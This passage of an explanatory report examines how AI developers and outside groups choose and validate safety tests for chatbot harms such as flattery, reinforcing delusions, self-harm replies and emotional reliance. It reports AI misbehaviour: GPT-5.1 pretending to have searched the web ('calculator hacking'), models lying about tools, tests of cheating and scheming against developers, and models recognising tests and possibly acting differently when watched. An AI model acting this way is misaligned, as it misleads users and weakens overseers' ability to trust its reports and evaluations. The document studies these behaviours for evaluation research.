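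The institute reported that some protections got worse after the teenage version launched. That version may not be the reason, because OpenAI also replaced ChatGPT's default models on 6 August, between some of the earlier tests and the later ones. To separate the effects of the two changes, the institute would have had to test adult and teenage accounts on the same days. The institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it assesses, but it says it has full control over what it publishes.

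### An outside test based on companies' data

Transluce, an organisation that studies the behaviour of AI models, published a test of mental health conversations in August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised data on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Transluce used the data to make its 157 simulated users more realistic, though it designed many of them as difficult cases. It then ran more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models from eight developers, and AI judges checked the conversations for 14 kinds of behaviour. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the behaviours and check the definitions.

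The newer models reinforced delusions or mania much less often, in about 2–36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Like OpenAI's scores, these are not rates among real users. Transluce could test the older models only through the service for software developers, because the companies had already removed them from their consumer apps. GPT-4o may have behaved differently in the app, which had its own safeguards. For the newer models, Transluce found that the apps were not generally safer than the developer service, apart from showing banners with sources of help.

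About half of the 14 behaviours were less clear-cut ones that Transluce identified during the work. One was helping with a story about suicide when details suggest that the story is about the user. A novelist may have good reasons to write about suicide, so a simple ban would be a mistake. But a test only for direct encouragement of suicide would miss this behaviour. Running one test can thus suggest the next without anyone being harmed first.

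Transluce also released its transcripts, simulated users and scoring rules. Other researchers who think a rule is too strict can change it and rescore the same conversations, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with its Production Benchmarks.

### From a harm to a condition of release

The tests by OpenAI, Transluce and the Youth AI Safety Institute had different origins but were developed in much the same way. Someone noticed a harm, or behaviour that might lead to one. Researchers, often with help from clinicians, defined it precisely enough for a person or a model to recognise it. They collected or wrote conversations likely to bring it out, decided how to score the answers, and tested several models. A developer could then change its model and run the test again. A standing test also had to be repeated on later models, with new conversations as the old ones became too easy.

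A rule for what happens when a model does badly is the easiest part to leave out. The Youth AI Safety Institute set a threshold of 95% for the five harms it considers most severe, and ChatGPT fell below it on three. OpenAI mainly compares each new model with the previous one. That is reasonable when the previous model was good, but small declines can add up. The drop in the emotional reliance score from 0.989 to 0.961 was not statistically significant. If the score dropped by the same amount with each of the next three models, it would reach 0.877, even though no model was significantly worse than the one before. So far, the scores have gone up and down without a steady decline.

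A fixed minimum would prevent that, but if the developer keeps making the test harder, the same model could pass in March and fail in September. The developer could instead choose a reference model, rerun it on every new version of the test, and refuse to release any model that does clearly worse. For self-harm, the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant would have been a natural choice. GPT-5.6 Sol would then have failed, and OpenAI would have had to explain the difference between its two results before the release instead of after.

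## Whether user harms should decide which evaluations are run

OpenAI made sycophancy tests part of its release process only after a flattering model had reached the public. It and other developers could turn this into a general rule and spend their testing time first on harms that have already happened to users. The argument for the rule has four steps:

1. Real use reveals harms that foresight misses.
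2. A harm that appears in one model is likely to recur in later ones.
3. Nobody has the time or money to test for everything.
4. Evaluators should therefore test first for the harms they have already seen.

The conclusion also rests on an unstated assumption, which is that harms nobody has seen yet can wait.

### Harms that leave a trace

One unforeseen problem is "calculator hacking". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. A user who thinks an answer came from a published source may trust it too much. The behaviour was new, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing a test for it in advance.

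The flattering update is a weaker example, because OpenAI's staff had already discussed sycophancy. They learned from users that it was urgent. That is useful too, since a team could easily think of 500 ways a chatbot could harm someone, and usage records help the team see which ones are happening.

However, users report only the harms they notice and can trace to the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 users the wrong deadline for a tax return, and 20% of them complain when the fine arrives. It also convinces 10,000 users that a worrying symptom is harmless, but only 0.5% of them later connect their illness with the conversation and complain. The developer receives 200 complaints about tax and 50 about symptoms. If it ranks problems by the number of complaints, it will write a test for tax deadlines first, although the other problem is ten times as common and much more serious.

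Searching for a harm also makes it look more common. In *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) describe this problem in drug safety. When doctors monitor some patients more closely, they can find more side effects, which makes those patients appear to suffer more of them. Similarly, a developer that starts searching conversations for delusions will find more delusions, which may seem to justify more tests for them. Meanwhile, perhaps nobody is searching for bad advice about pensions. The UK institute runs the same risk by choosing harms that it could track.

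Developers can reduce this bias by searching conversations that nobody complained about and by interviewing users some weeks later. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, say that complaints and serious incidents alone are unlikely to be enough for monitoring AI in healthcare. But even a thorough search of conversations won't find the call centre agent who lost his job, because he never talked to the chatbot.

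### Old failures and new ones

There is good evidence that failures recur, at least among closely related models. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, including sexual content and lying to the user about tools. They tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave by having it reply to conversations from earlier models. They also made a crude forecast by assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The first method was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds and no more accurate overall.

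Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues still found it in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. It was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT across the GPT-5 models they studied, which were in use between August 2025 and March 2026.

Even so, the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The two models were also closely related and used for much the same work. A chatbot that gains access to its users' bank accounts could fail in ways that no earlier chatbot could have, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after a sudden change in what models can do.

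The recurrence of failures is therefore a strong reason to keep running old tests, but a weaker reason to limit new tests to past failures. A developer that already has a test for calculator hacking can run it on every new model with little extra work.

### What is scarce

Rerunning an automated test takes few resources, so developers mainly have to ration experts' time, trials with human participants and the last few weeks before a release. These resources are not always interchangeable. A psychiatrist who spends a month writing criteria for conversations about suicide takes nothing away from research on dangerous viruses, because she couldn't have done that research.

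Work on one kind of harm can help with another. In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) describe how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models. They found that established harms, such as bias and breaches of privacy, call for much the same methods, infrastructure and institutions as emerging risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons. A company that has learned to check whether its AI judges agree with human experts can use that skill to evaluate both kinds of harm.

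Still, a developer may have money for only one more trial, so someone has to decide which experts to hire and what they should do first.

### When nobody has seen a case

Some harms are so severe that one case is too many, and so rare that even a very large sample may contain none. Finding no cases is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds.

Suppose a developer checks *n* randomly chosen conversations and finds no case of a particular harm. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

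(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the *rule of three*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, gives the same rule for trials in which no patient had the suspected side effect.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations. If a developer checked that many and found no case of some harm, the rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 1,300,000, or about 2.3 per million. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 2,300 cases in ten days.

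| Conversations checked without finding a case | Highest rate still consistent with the result | Cases in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 per million | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 30 per million | 30,000 |
| 1.3 million | 2.3 per million | 2,300 |
| 3 billion | 0.001 per million | 1 |

The guide also tells researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects, how many patients took part and for how long. The figures in the table hold only if the developer's classifier catches every case and the sample resembles the rest of the chatbot's use. If the classifier catches only half the cases, the figures all double. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, among others, so finding no harm in a sample like theirs couldn't rule out harm in those conversations.

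Because the 1.3 million conversations were pooled from four releases, finding no cases among them would set a looser limit on the rate for any single release than on the overall rate. If each release supplied a quarter of the conversations, the limit for a single release would be about 9.2 per million.

Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. The chance of missing it would be about 90%, even though a billion conversations would contain about 100 such failures. They suggest that future studies sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. For example, suppose that 1% of conversations are about biology, and that these include every successful request for help with a pathogen. If a million sampled biology conversations contained no such request,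 the upper limit on the rate of these requests would fall to 0.03 per million conversations overall, or 30 in a billion.

This is a large improvement, but it works only if the developer already suspects that it should look at biology. Past conversations may also contain few requests that earlier models could not fulfill.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Another problem with waiting for evidence of harm is Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows much about its effects. By the time its harms are apparent, Collingridge wrote in 1980, "control has become costly and slow".

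A school that has used an AI tutor for one term can drop it fairly easily. After five years, the teachers may have planned every lesson around it and the school may have thrown out its textbooks. If researchers then found that pupils were learning less, the school would have far better evidence about the tutor than it had after one term, but would find it much harder to drop.

Being able to act also takes more than technical skill. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. For instance, a developer's engineers might know how to improve the tutor, but the education ministry might have no power to require it.

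Collingridge's response to the dilemma was that societies should favour technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and keep alternatives available in case a choice turns out badly. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), argue that many people who cite the dilemma overlook this advice. The dilemma is often taken as an argument for better forecasting instead. The school could follow Collingridge's advice by keeping its textbooks and teaching some classes without the tutor.

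By this standard, the flattering update was a fairly easy mistake to correct, because OpenAI could restore the previous version within days. A company that lets people download its model can't do the same, because it can't recall their copies. A developer also can't easily reverse a slow harm, such as users losing touch with friends over several years.

The case for learning from user harms is therefore good where developers can find and undo mistakes quickly, but much weaker for harms that are slow to appear or impossible to reverse. Collingridge's approach also doesn't specify who should judge whether something was a mistake. Genus and Stirling criticise him for not explaining how to identify the people a technology affects, or how to give them real influence over decisions.

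### Foresight and monitoring together

Google DeepMind's 2024 account describes two ways to find risks to test for. The first is foresight, which Weidinger and colleagues think works best in teams that understand both the new technology and the society around it. Before launching Gemini, the company assessed the likely impacts of models still in development and drew on published surveys of risks. The second is monitoring real incidents to check whether the expected harms occur and to learn about unexpected ones.

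Each approach led to different tests. The company learned from monitoring earlier releases that users would probably ask about medicine, employment and current affairs, so it examined answers on those subjects especially closely. Internal reviews of early models that could handle images showed that it needed better ways to measure bias. In one kind of test, an evaluator shows the model a photograph and asks what level of education the person has. This usually can't be determined from a photograph, so a model that answers anyway may be relying on a stereotype, and the company could test for this without waiting for anyone to complain.

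Foresight has biases too, because it depends on which experts a company consults and what they believe. Collingridge was wary of expert authority, and Genus and Stirling give an example from the 1930s, when findings by the leading scientific authority on environmental lead resulted in a mistaken limit for safe exposure. An AI company whose advisers are mostly biologists and security specialists might overlook harms such as debt or loneliness.

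By November 2026, Montgomery-Taylor and other health researchers at Google were using a more specific method to choose tests. They start with what they call a *Critical User Journey*, which describes the user, her goal and the tasks she does to reach it. They then ask what could go wrong with accuracy, safety and usefulness, including when people misuse the system. They consider safety most important when a member of the public checks her symptoms, because the model might miss a sign that she needs urgent care or frighten her unnecessarily. For a doctor who uses AI to summarise clinical notes, they put accuracy first.

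This method begins with expected uses rather than past harms, so it can produce a test before anyone gets hurt, but it will miss uses the team didn't think of. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues therefore say that what developers learn after release must influence which evaluations they prioritize next. They describe formalizing this feedback as the next frontier, which suggests it is not yet routine.

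OpenAI still draws many of its tests from difficult conversations, but Williams and colleagues also describe a way to look for unfamiliar failures before release. The new model writes the next reply in a large sample of old conversations, and another AI looks for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't on the company's list. OpenAI can then add them to the list and estimate how common they are. In a retrospective test, this would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. This is only one success, with a fairly common failure, but it shows that a developer can sometimes use past conversations to find a problem it wasn't already testing for.

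### What safety frameworks say about new risks

Companies choose their tests for catastrophic risks differently. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish *frontier safety frameworks*, which explain how they will identify and manage the most serious risks from their most advanced models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria.

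Two of the criteria are whether the company has a process for finding risks that emerge only after release, and whether finding one would lead it to do new *risk modelling*, which means working out step by step how the risk could cause harm.

| Company | Process for finding new risks after release | New risks lead to new risk modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 50% | 75% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | 10% | 10% |
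| Anthropic | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon, NVIDIA, xAI | 10% | 0% |
| Magic, Naver | 0% | 0% |

On this scale, 10% means a framework barely mentions the subject. Meta did best because it committed to designing new assessments for newly identified threats. But its process starts only when a model could enable someone to carry out an entire threat scenario, so it may miss a model that helps with most steps.

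Some companies once promised more than they do now. An early version of OpenAI's framework included a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk. Google DeepMind's framework used to list the evidence that monitoring should draw on, including incidents of misuse and attempted misuse. In a later version, the company replaced this list with the general term "post-market monitoring".

These scores are for written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. SaferAI also helped write the second-place framework, which belongs to G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic published a new version of its policy in February 2026, too late for this assessment. The frameworks deal with catastrophes, so OpenAI's 10% does not measure its procedure for sensitive conversations. Still, the low scores suggest that the process for turning findings from real use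 into new tests is much better developed for everyday harms than for catastrophic ones.

### Four rules and three tests

Suppose a developer has time to write only one of three new tests. All the figures below are invented.

| Possible test | Cases a year | Harm per case | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery of bad plans | 1,000,000 | $50 | $50 million |
| Wrong advice about medicines | 20,000 | $5,000 | $100 million |
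| Help with making a pathogen | None so far, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of one | $500 billion | $50 million |

If the developer chooses evaluations by the *observed frequency* of harms, it will test for flattery. This rule requires no predictions about the future, but it gives equal weight to a user who wastes an afternoon and a user who ends up in hospital.

If a developer chooses by *expected harm*, which is likelihood multiplied by severity, it will test first for wrong advice about medicines. Stelling and colleagues found versions of this rule in the frameworks of Cohere and NVIDIA. It is the most sensible of the four rules in principle, but the result depends on the chance of a disaster with a pathogen, which nobody knows. Raising the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 raises the expected harm from $50 million to $500 million, and the pathogen test comes first once the estimate passes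 1 in 5,000.

Experience can't settle which figure is right. Three years without a disaster would rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above 63%.

With a *severity threshold*, a developer does not need an exact probability. It tests for any plausible harm above a certain size, which in this example means the pathogen. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. However, a threshold for single disasters can exclude a harm that is small in each case but large in total, such as the $100 million of harm from wrong advice about medicines. OpenAI and Meta also consider whether a risk is instantaneous or irremediable, and it is doubtful whether gradual emotional reliance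 is either.

The remaining rule, suggested by Weidinger and colleagues, is to divide the work so that each test is run by the evaluator best placed to run it. The developer has the conversations needed to study flattery, a hospital has pharmacists who can judge advice about medicines, and a government institute may have biologists with security clearance. Together they could run all three tests. But the rule works only if each evaluator has access to the model and enough money to do its share. A harm that nobody is well placed to study will also go untested.

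None of these rules accounts for how much harm a test would prevent. If a test for flattery led to changes that halved the harm, it would prevent $25 million a year. If a medicines test led to changes that removed only a tenth of the harm, it would prevent $10 million a year, even though the problem is twice as large. A developer will often know how much harm a test would prevent better than it knows the chance of a catastrophe, because it can look at how well earlier fixes worked.

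### Present harms and catastrophic risks

People who put present harms first have a good case, because their evidence concerns real users and they can test a fix by checking whether the harm became less common. They can also reasonably object that if an imagined disaster is large enough, it will outweigh any real harm, even when the evidence for the disaster is weak. Cohere takes a similarly cautious view in its framework, which excludes radiological and nuclear risks and the danger of AI systems copying themselves, on the grounds that studies of their likelihood are still limited and often lack a clear account of how harm would occur.

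Stelling and colleagues argue that learning from accidents may not be good enough for advanced AI. Industries such as aviation became safer partly by investigating crashes, but a biological attack or the loss of control over an AI system could be irreversible. Capabilities may also improve faster than safeguards, and a model might conceal what it can do. Stelling and colleagues criticise Cohere for not saying what evidence would change its mind. That criticism is fair, because a company that waits for better evidence before running any tests does not help produce that evidence.

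The two sides disagree more about what to do when the probability is unknown than about any particular test. If the developer knows only that the yearly chance of the pathogen is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is between $5 million and $500 million, which would rank the test last at the low end and first at the high end. The developer would do better to decide by whether people can correct a mistake, which was Collingridge's concern. By that standard, it can rely on its users' experience to learn about flattery, as long as it looks carefully and acts quickly, but not to learn about pathogens.

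A developer should therefore base most of its tests for everyday use on harms to users, but not all of its tests overall. It could reserve a fixed share of its experts' time, perhaps a quarter, for severe and irreversible harms that nobody has yet seen. The size of the share would be a matter of judgement, but fixing it in advance would stop a month with many complaints from taking up all of the experts' time.

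Records of use can still help with that part of the work, because they include failed attempts that harmed nobody. If users start getting correct answers on two of the five steps needed to make a pathogen, when earlier models gave them none, the developer has a reason to test the other three. Google DeepMind's framework used to list attempted misuse as something to monitor, and the company would lose nothing by restoring that sentence.

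## Whether the new tests predict what happens to users

Even a test for the right harms can give misleading scores. A test is useful before a release if models that do better on it also behave better with real users, and if those users are better off as a result. This is a question of *external validity*, meaning how far a test result holds in real use. Researchers now have some evidence about whether test scores predict a model's later behaviour, but they know much less about how that behaviour affects people.

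### Why a test made of old failures can mislead

Developers build many tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly. These tests favour newer models, as the last comparison of GPT-5 versions showed, and they can also contain the wrong mix of conversations.

Suppose users complain mostly about a chatbot agreeing that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The developer builds a test in which 90% of the conversations involve obvious delusions like this one and 10% involve subtler ones, such as a man slowly becoming convinced that he has overturned modern physics. Suppose also that in real use, the subtler kind is nine times as common as the obvious kind.

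| | Bad replies to obvious delusions | Bad replies to subtle delusions | Bad replies in the test | Bad replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 10% | 37% | 13% |
| New model | 5% | 15% | 6% | 14% |

On the test, the new model looks about six times as good as the old one, but real users are slightly worse off with it. The developer could correct for this by scoring the two kinds of conversation separately and weighting the scores by how common each kind is in real use. For the new model, that gives an overall rate of 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 15% = 14%. This method doesn't work for a kind of conversation that the test leaves out.

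OpenAI's two new tests of October 2025 showed larger improvements than the company found in real conversations. For self-harm, the test results and the real-conversation results were much closer. Failures on the self-harm test fell by about 61%, and OpenAI estimated that bad answers in real conversations fell by 65%. The estimate for real conversations also reflects other safeguards that the company was adding, so the match may be partly coincidence.

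### Replaying real conversations

Even if such a test exaggerates an improvement, it might still show whether a model is getting better or worse. Williams and colleagues checked this for ChatGPT. They compared OpenAI's tests made of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave with a method they call *deployment simulation*, which has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
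2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another AI model check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use the share of replies that show each kind as a forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, check the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the results.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, 700,000 of them from GPT-5.4. Both methods covered nine kinds of misbehaviour, which gave 27 comparisons between one model and the next. In 13 of these, the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), while the tests built from old failures did so in seven (54%), hardly better than chance.

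That gap depends heavily on extremism, which accounted for three of the older tests' six mistakes. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism test, so it could not register any change, while the rate in real use rose, fell and rose again. Without extremism, simulation scores nine out of ten and the older tests score seven. The gap is therefore partly due to OpenAI still running a test that no longer distinguished between models.

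The 13 comparisons also include none of the harms that OpenAI's newer tests address. Emotional reliance and delusions were not among the nine kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate for self-harm never changed enough to be included. Across all 20 kinds, simulation predicted the direction of the larger changes 84% of the time.

### How often a model will misbehave

It is harder to forecast a rate than a direction. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000.

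| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe replies about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The forecast for lying about tools correctly predicted that the rate would triple, but the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

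For the three harms at the bottom of the table, OpenAI would have come closer by assuming that nothing would change. The numbers for delusions and self-harm are small. A rate of 5.1 per 100,000 is about ten cases among the 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, so chance could explain the apparent fall in unsafe replies about self-harm. For emotional reliance, the forecast was slightly better than the previous model's rate, but the actual rate rose to two and a half times the previous one. Chance can't easily explain that rise, though users may also have started talking to ChatGPT about different things.

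Over all 20 kinds, assuming no change did as well as the forecasts. That assumption is hard to improve on when most rates stay roughly the same, but it can never predict a change. Simulation was closer than the assumption for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, a developer does not know before the release which rates are about to change.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to the simulator. They had GPT-5.4 reply to openings from its own real conversations, which should have reproduced its real rates but often did not. They calculate that with a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between how they generated replies and how ChatGPT does, which they have since dealt with. They had already improved the simulator once after GPT-5.4 came out, though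 before they looked at its real results, so the forecasts were not strictly made before release.

People outside OpenAI can run a weaker version of the method. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. Forecasts based on WildChat identified the worse of two models 64% of the time. They were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations.

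The simulation covers only one reply. Everything before it comes from a conversation with an older model, so a new model that misleads users over twenty messages would have little chance to do so. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

A better simulator would still forecast only what the model writes. Nobody reads the replies in a simulation, so it can't measure whether users would believe them, ignore them or act on them. If OpenAI had correctly forecast that 32 in every 100,000 replies would encourage emotional reliance, it still wouldn't have known whether any user would see less of their friends.

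### Whole conversations with simulated users

Transluce's August 2026 evaluation covers more of the conversation because its 157 simulated users respond to what the model says. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2–36% of conversations, compared with 69–82% for three older models.

Testing every model on the same simulated users makes the comparison much fairer than one based on real conversations, since a newer model may attract different people. The improvement is too large to be explained by sampling error. But the results don't measure rates among real users, because many of the simulated users were designed to be difficult cases.

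Transluce used the anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic to design and check its simulations. The data helps make the conversations realistic, but it can't show how a real person would have reacted to the replies.

For some behaviours the missing step matters less. Transluce describes half of its 14 behaviours as clinically validated, with a well-understood effect on people in crisis. A developer doesn't need a trial to know that it must fix a model that encourages a suicidal person to attempt suicide. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide. The remaining problems tended to arise when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping to write farewell notes to relatives. The other seven behaviours are more exploratory, and a fall in their rates is weaker evidence that users are safer.

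OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to compare their consumer apps with the developer service, which most outside evaluators use. The apps were not generally safer, which suggests that tests of these companies' newer models through the developer service apply fairly well to the apps, at least for people in crisis. This may not hold for the older models. If the app used to block some of GPT-4o's worst replies, users have gained less than the fall from 69–82% implies.

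Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce told Axios that failures will always occur and that the solution is to anticipate them. Transluce wants to adapt the method to other subjects, potentially including eating disorders and harmful manipulation. It would need some evidence of which replies do harm in those subjects too.

### The 809 metrics of ImpactBench

In October 2026, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues published a much broader test, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They tested ten models on subjects from learning and creativity to money and physical health, using 809 metrics taken from 26 benchmarks. Each metric is a rule for recognising one behaviour. Of these behaviours, 460 are desirable, such as encouraging users to examine their own reasoning, and 349 are undesirable, such as using pet names.

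For each metric, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three situations, each with a teenager and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six messages, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the behaviour occurred. Testing ten models this way produced 48,540 conversations. The ten models showed the desirable behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the undesirable ones 53.1% of the time.

The researchers instructed the simulated user to bring out failures, so these rates don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use either. Experts who reviewed a sample thought that 71% of the conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model. In one conversation, a user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help him weigh a secure but dull job against an offer in another city. The model set out the considerations, but he lost patience and demanded a definite answer, and it told him, "Turn down this offer."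 This counted as a failure because the model had made the decision for him. But he had asked for a decision, and a friend might have given him one. The metric doesn't cover whether the advice was good or whether he followed it, so it can't show whether he was worse off.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call their metrics behavioural proxies and say that passing one on independence, for example, does not show that users become more independent. Their public website is easier to misread because it gives each model an "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades. GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B− for "overall impact" and an F for promoting learning. Medical research connects the salt listed on a food label with blood pressure, but there is little corresponding research on chatbots, and the trials described earlier mostly found small effects or none. The model got the F because it tends to do the work for a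 simulated student who presses it to. This does not show that a child who uses the model will learn less, as a parent might assume, and the students in Sierra Leone learned more mathematics when their teachers planned the lessons around a chatbot.

Some individual results also need checking. On one benchmark about intruding on users' planning, all ten models showed every undesirable behaviour in every conversation. The researchers say they need to examine the rules and judgements before blaming the models, and they are right, since a rule that every model always breaks may be counting ordinary help as intrusion. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested, and it came second to GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model. Luna may have deserved that rank, but a model might favour replies like its own. An easy check would be to have another company's model judge a sample again.

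ImpactBench's breadth is still valuable. Models differed far more in how well they avoided undesirable behaviours (from 30% to 68%) than in how often they showed desirable ones (from 59% to 75%). A company that tested only whether its model was supportive and informative would miss most of the difference between good and bad models.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of conventional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations looked much more like real use, as expected, since real users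 wrote the openings.

These conventional tests covered mathematics, programming, cheating on tasks and scheming against developers, and none involved a user in distress. A conversation with a well-made simulated patient may be harder to recognise as a test. Spotting a test when asked is also different from noticing one unprompted. GPT-5.2 wrote in its private reasoning that it might be in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of the cheating and scheming cases. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations.

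If a model behaves better when it expects someone to check, recognising a test would usually make it look safer than it is. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues mention that a model may instead misbehave because it takes the test for a performance. They could not rule out either effect in ImpactBench. A developer could look for a difference by comparing a model's replies to simulated users with its replies to similar real users after release. If the model reinforces delusions in 3% of the simulated conversations and 12% of the real ones, the test understates how often this happens, whether or not the model recognised the test.

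### When experts disagree about a good reply

All of these tests need a rule for what counts as a bad reply, and experts do not always agree on one. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations for OpenAI in 2025, they reached the same verdict 71–77% of the time.

How good 74% agreement is depends on how often the clinicians would agree by chance. If two clinicians each approved of half the answers at random, they would agree 50% of the time, and 74% would be (74 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 48% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If they each approved of 80% of the answers at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 74% would be only 19% of the way. OpenAI calls its clinicians' agreement "fair".

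The clinicians also found a smaller improvement than the automated tests measured. They judged that the October 2025 model gave 39–52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. The automated tests for delusions and emotional reliance showed reductions of 90% or more, but relative to the August version of GPT-5. Because the baselines differ, the two sets of figures can't show which assessment was more accurate.

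Agreement was lower still on parts of ImpactBench. For the four metrics that several outside experts rated, pairs of experts agreed between 44% and 73% of the time. They agreed least on whether a model was helping a student to learn in steps. The AI judge matched the experts' majority verdict in 83% of cases. That is encouraging, but a majority vote hides disagreements among the experts, and the result doesn't show how well the judge does on the other 805 metrics.

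If experts disagree about one reply in four, a rise in a model's score from 0.96 to 0.98 may depend on whose opinion went into the rules. Test developers handle such disagreement differently. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, had held repeated training sessions and group discussions to bring his experts closer to agreement, and said that even psychiatrists struggled to identify harm. Another thought that disagreement was inherent in the subject, because people in different places have different ideas of what is safe, and that a benchmark should include the range of their views.

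Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks in which 94% disclosed uncertainty about how to label their items, and many excluded borderline items that people disagree about. Excluding them makes the scores more consistent but the test less like real life. Transluce found that the newest models did well with users in obvious crisis but less well in unclear cases, such as a story about suicide that might be about the user. A benchmark without borderline cases would miss this weaker performance.

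### Harms that build up over months

The length of a conversation can matter as much as its subject. Psychologists and psychiatrists at the City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with delusions, drawing on published case studies and advice from psychiatrists who had treated such patients, according to Futurism. 404 Media reported that the safer chatbots became more cautious as the conversation went on, while Grok and Gemini did worst. OpenAI had found in 2025 that the newer of two versions of ChatGPT was better at staying safe in long conversations. A test that stops after six messages could therefore make a model look safer or less safe than a test of sixty would.

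Even a conversation of sixty messages takes only an evening, and some harms could take months to build up. Suppose that using a chatbot leads someone to spend 1% less time with friends each week than the week before. After a year she spends about 59% (0.99⁵²) as much time with them as she used to. No single conversation would look alarming, and a judge who read all of them might find no reply to object to. OpenAI acknowledges a similar difficulty with risks to users' safety, where the signs may be subtle and spread across many messages.

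Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that dependency and loss of skills build up over months of interaction, and that fixed tests of content before release cannot detect them even in principle. This is true of the harms themselves, since there are no users yet to become dependent, but it is too strong a claim about the chatbot behaviour that leads to them. A test can detect that a chatbot discourages a user from calling her sister, though it can't establish how many users will stop calling.

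Williams and Scurrell suggest measuring how long users take to leave a conversation, how often they come back, and how much time they spend with AI compared with people. A company could get the first two from its own records but would have to ask users about the third. None of these measures proves harm, since someone may come back every day to learn Spanish with the chatbot. Williams and Scurrell also treat loss of skills among people who are still learning them as a hypothesis to measure, not an established finding.

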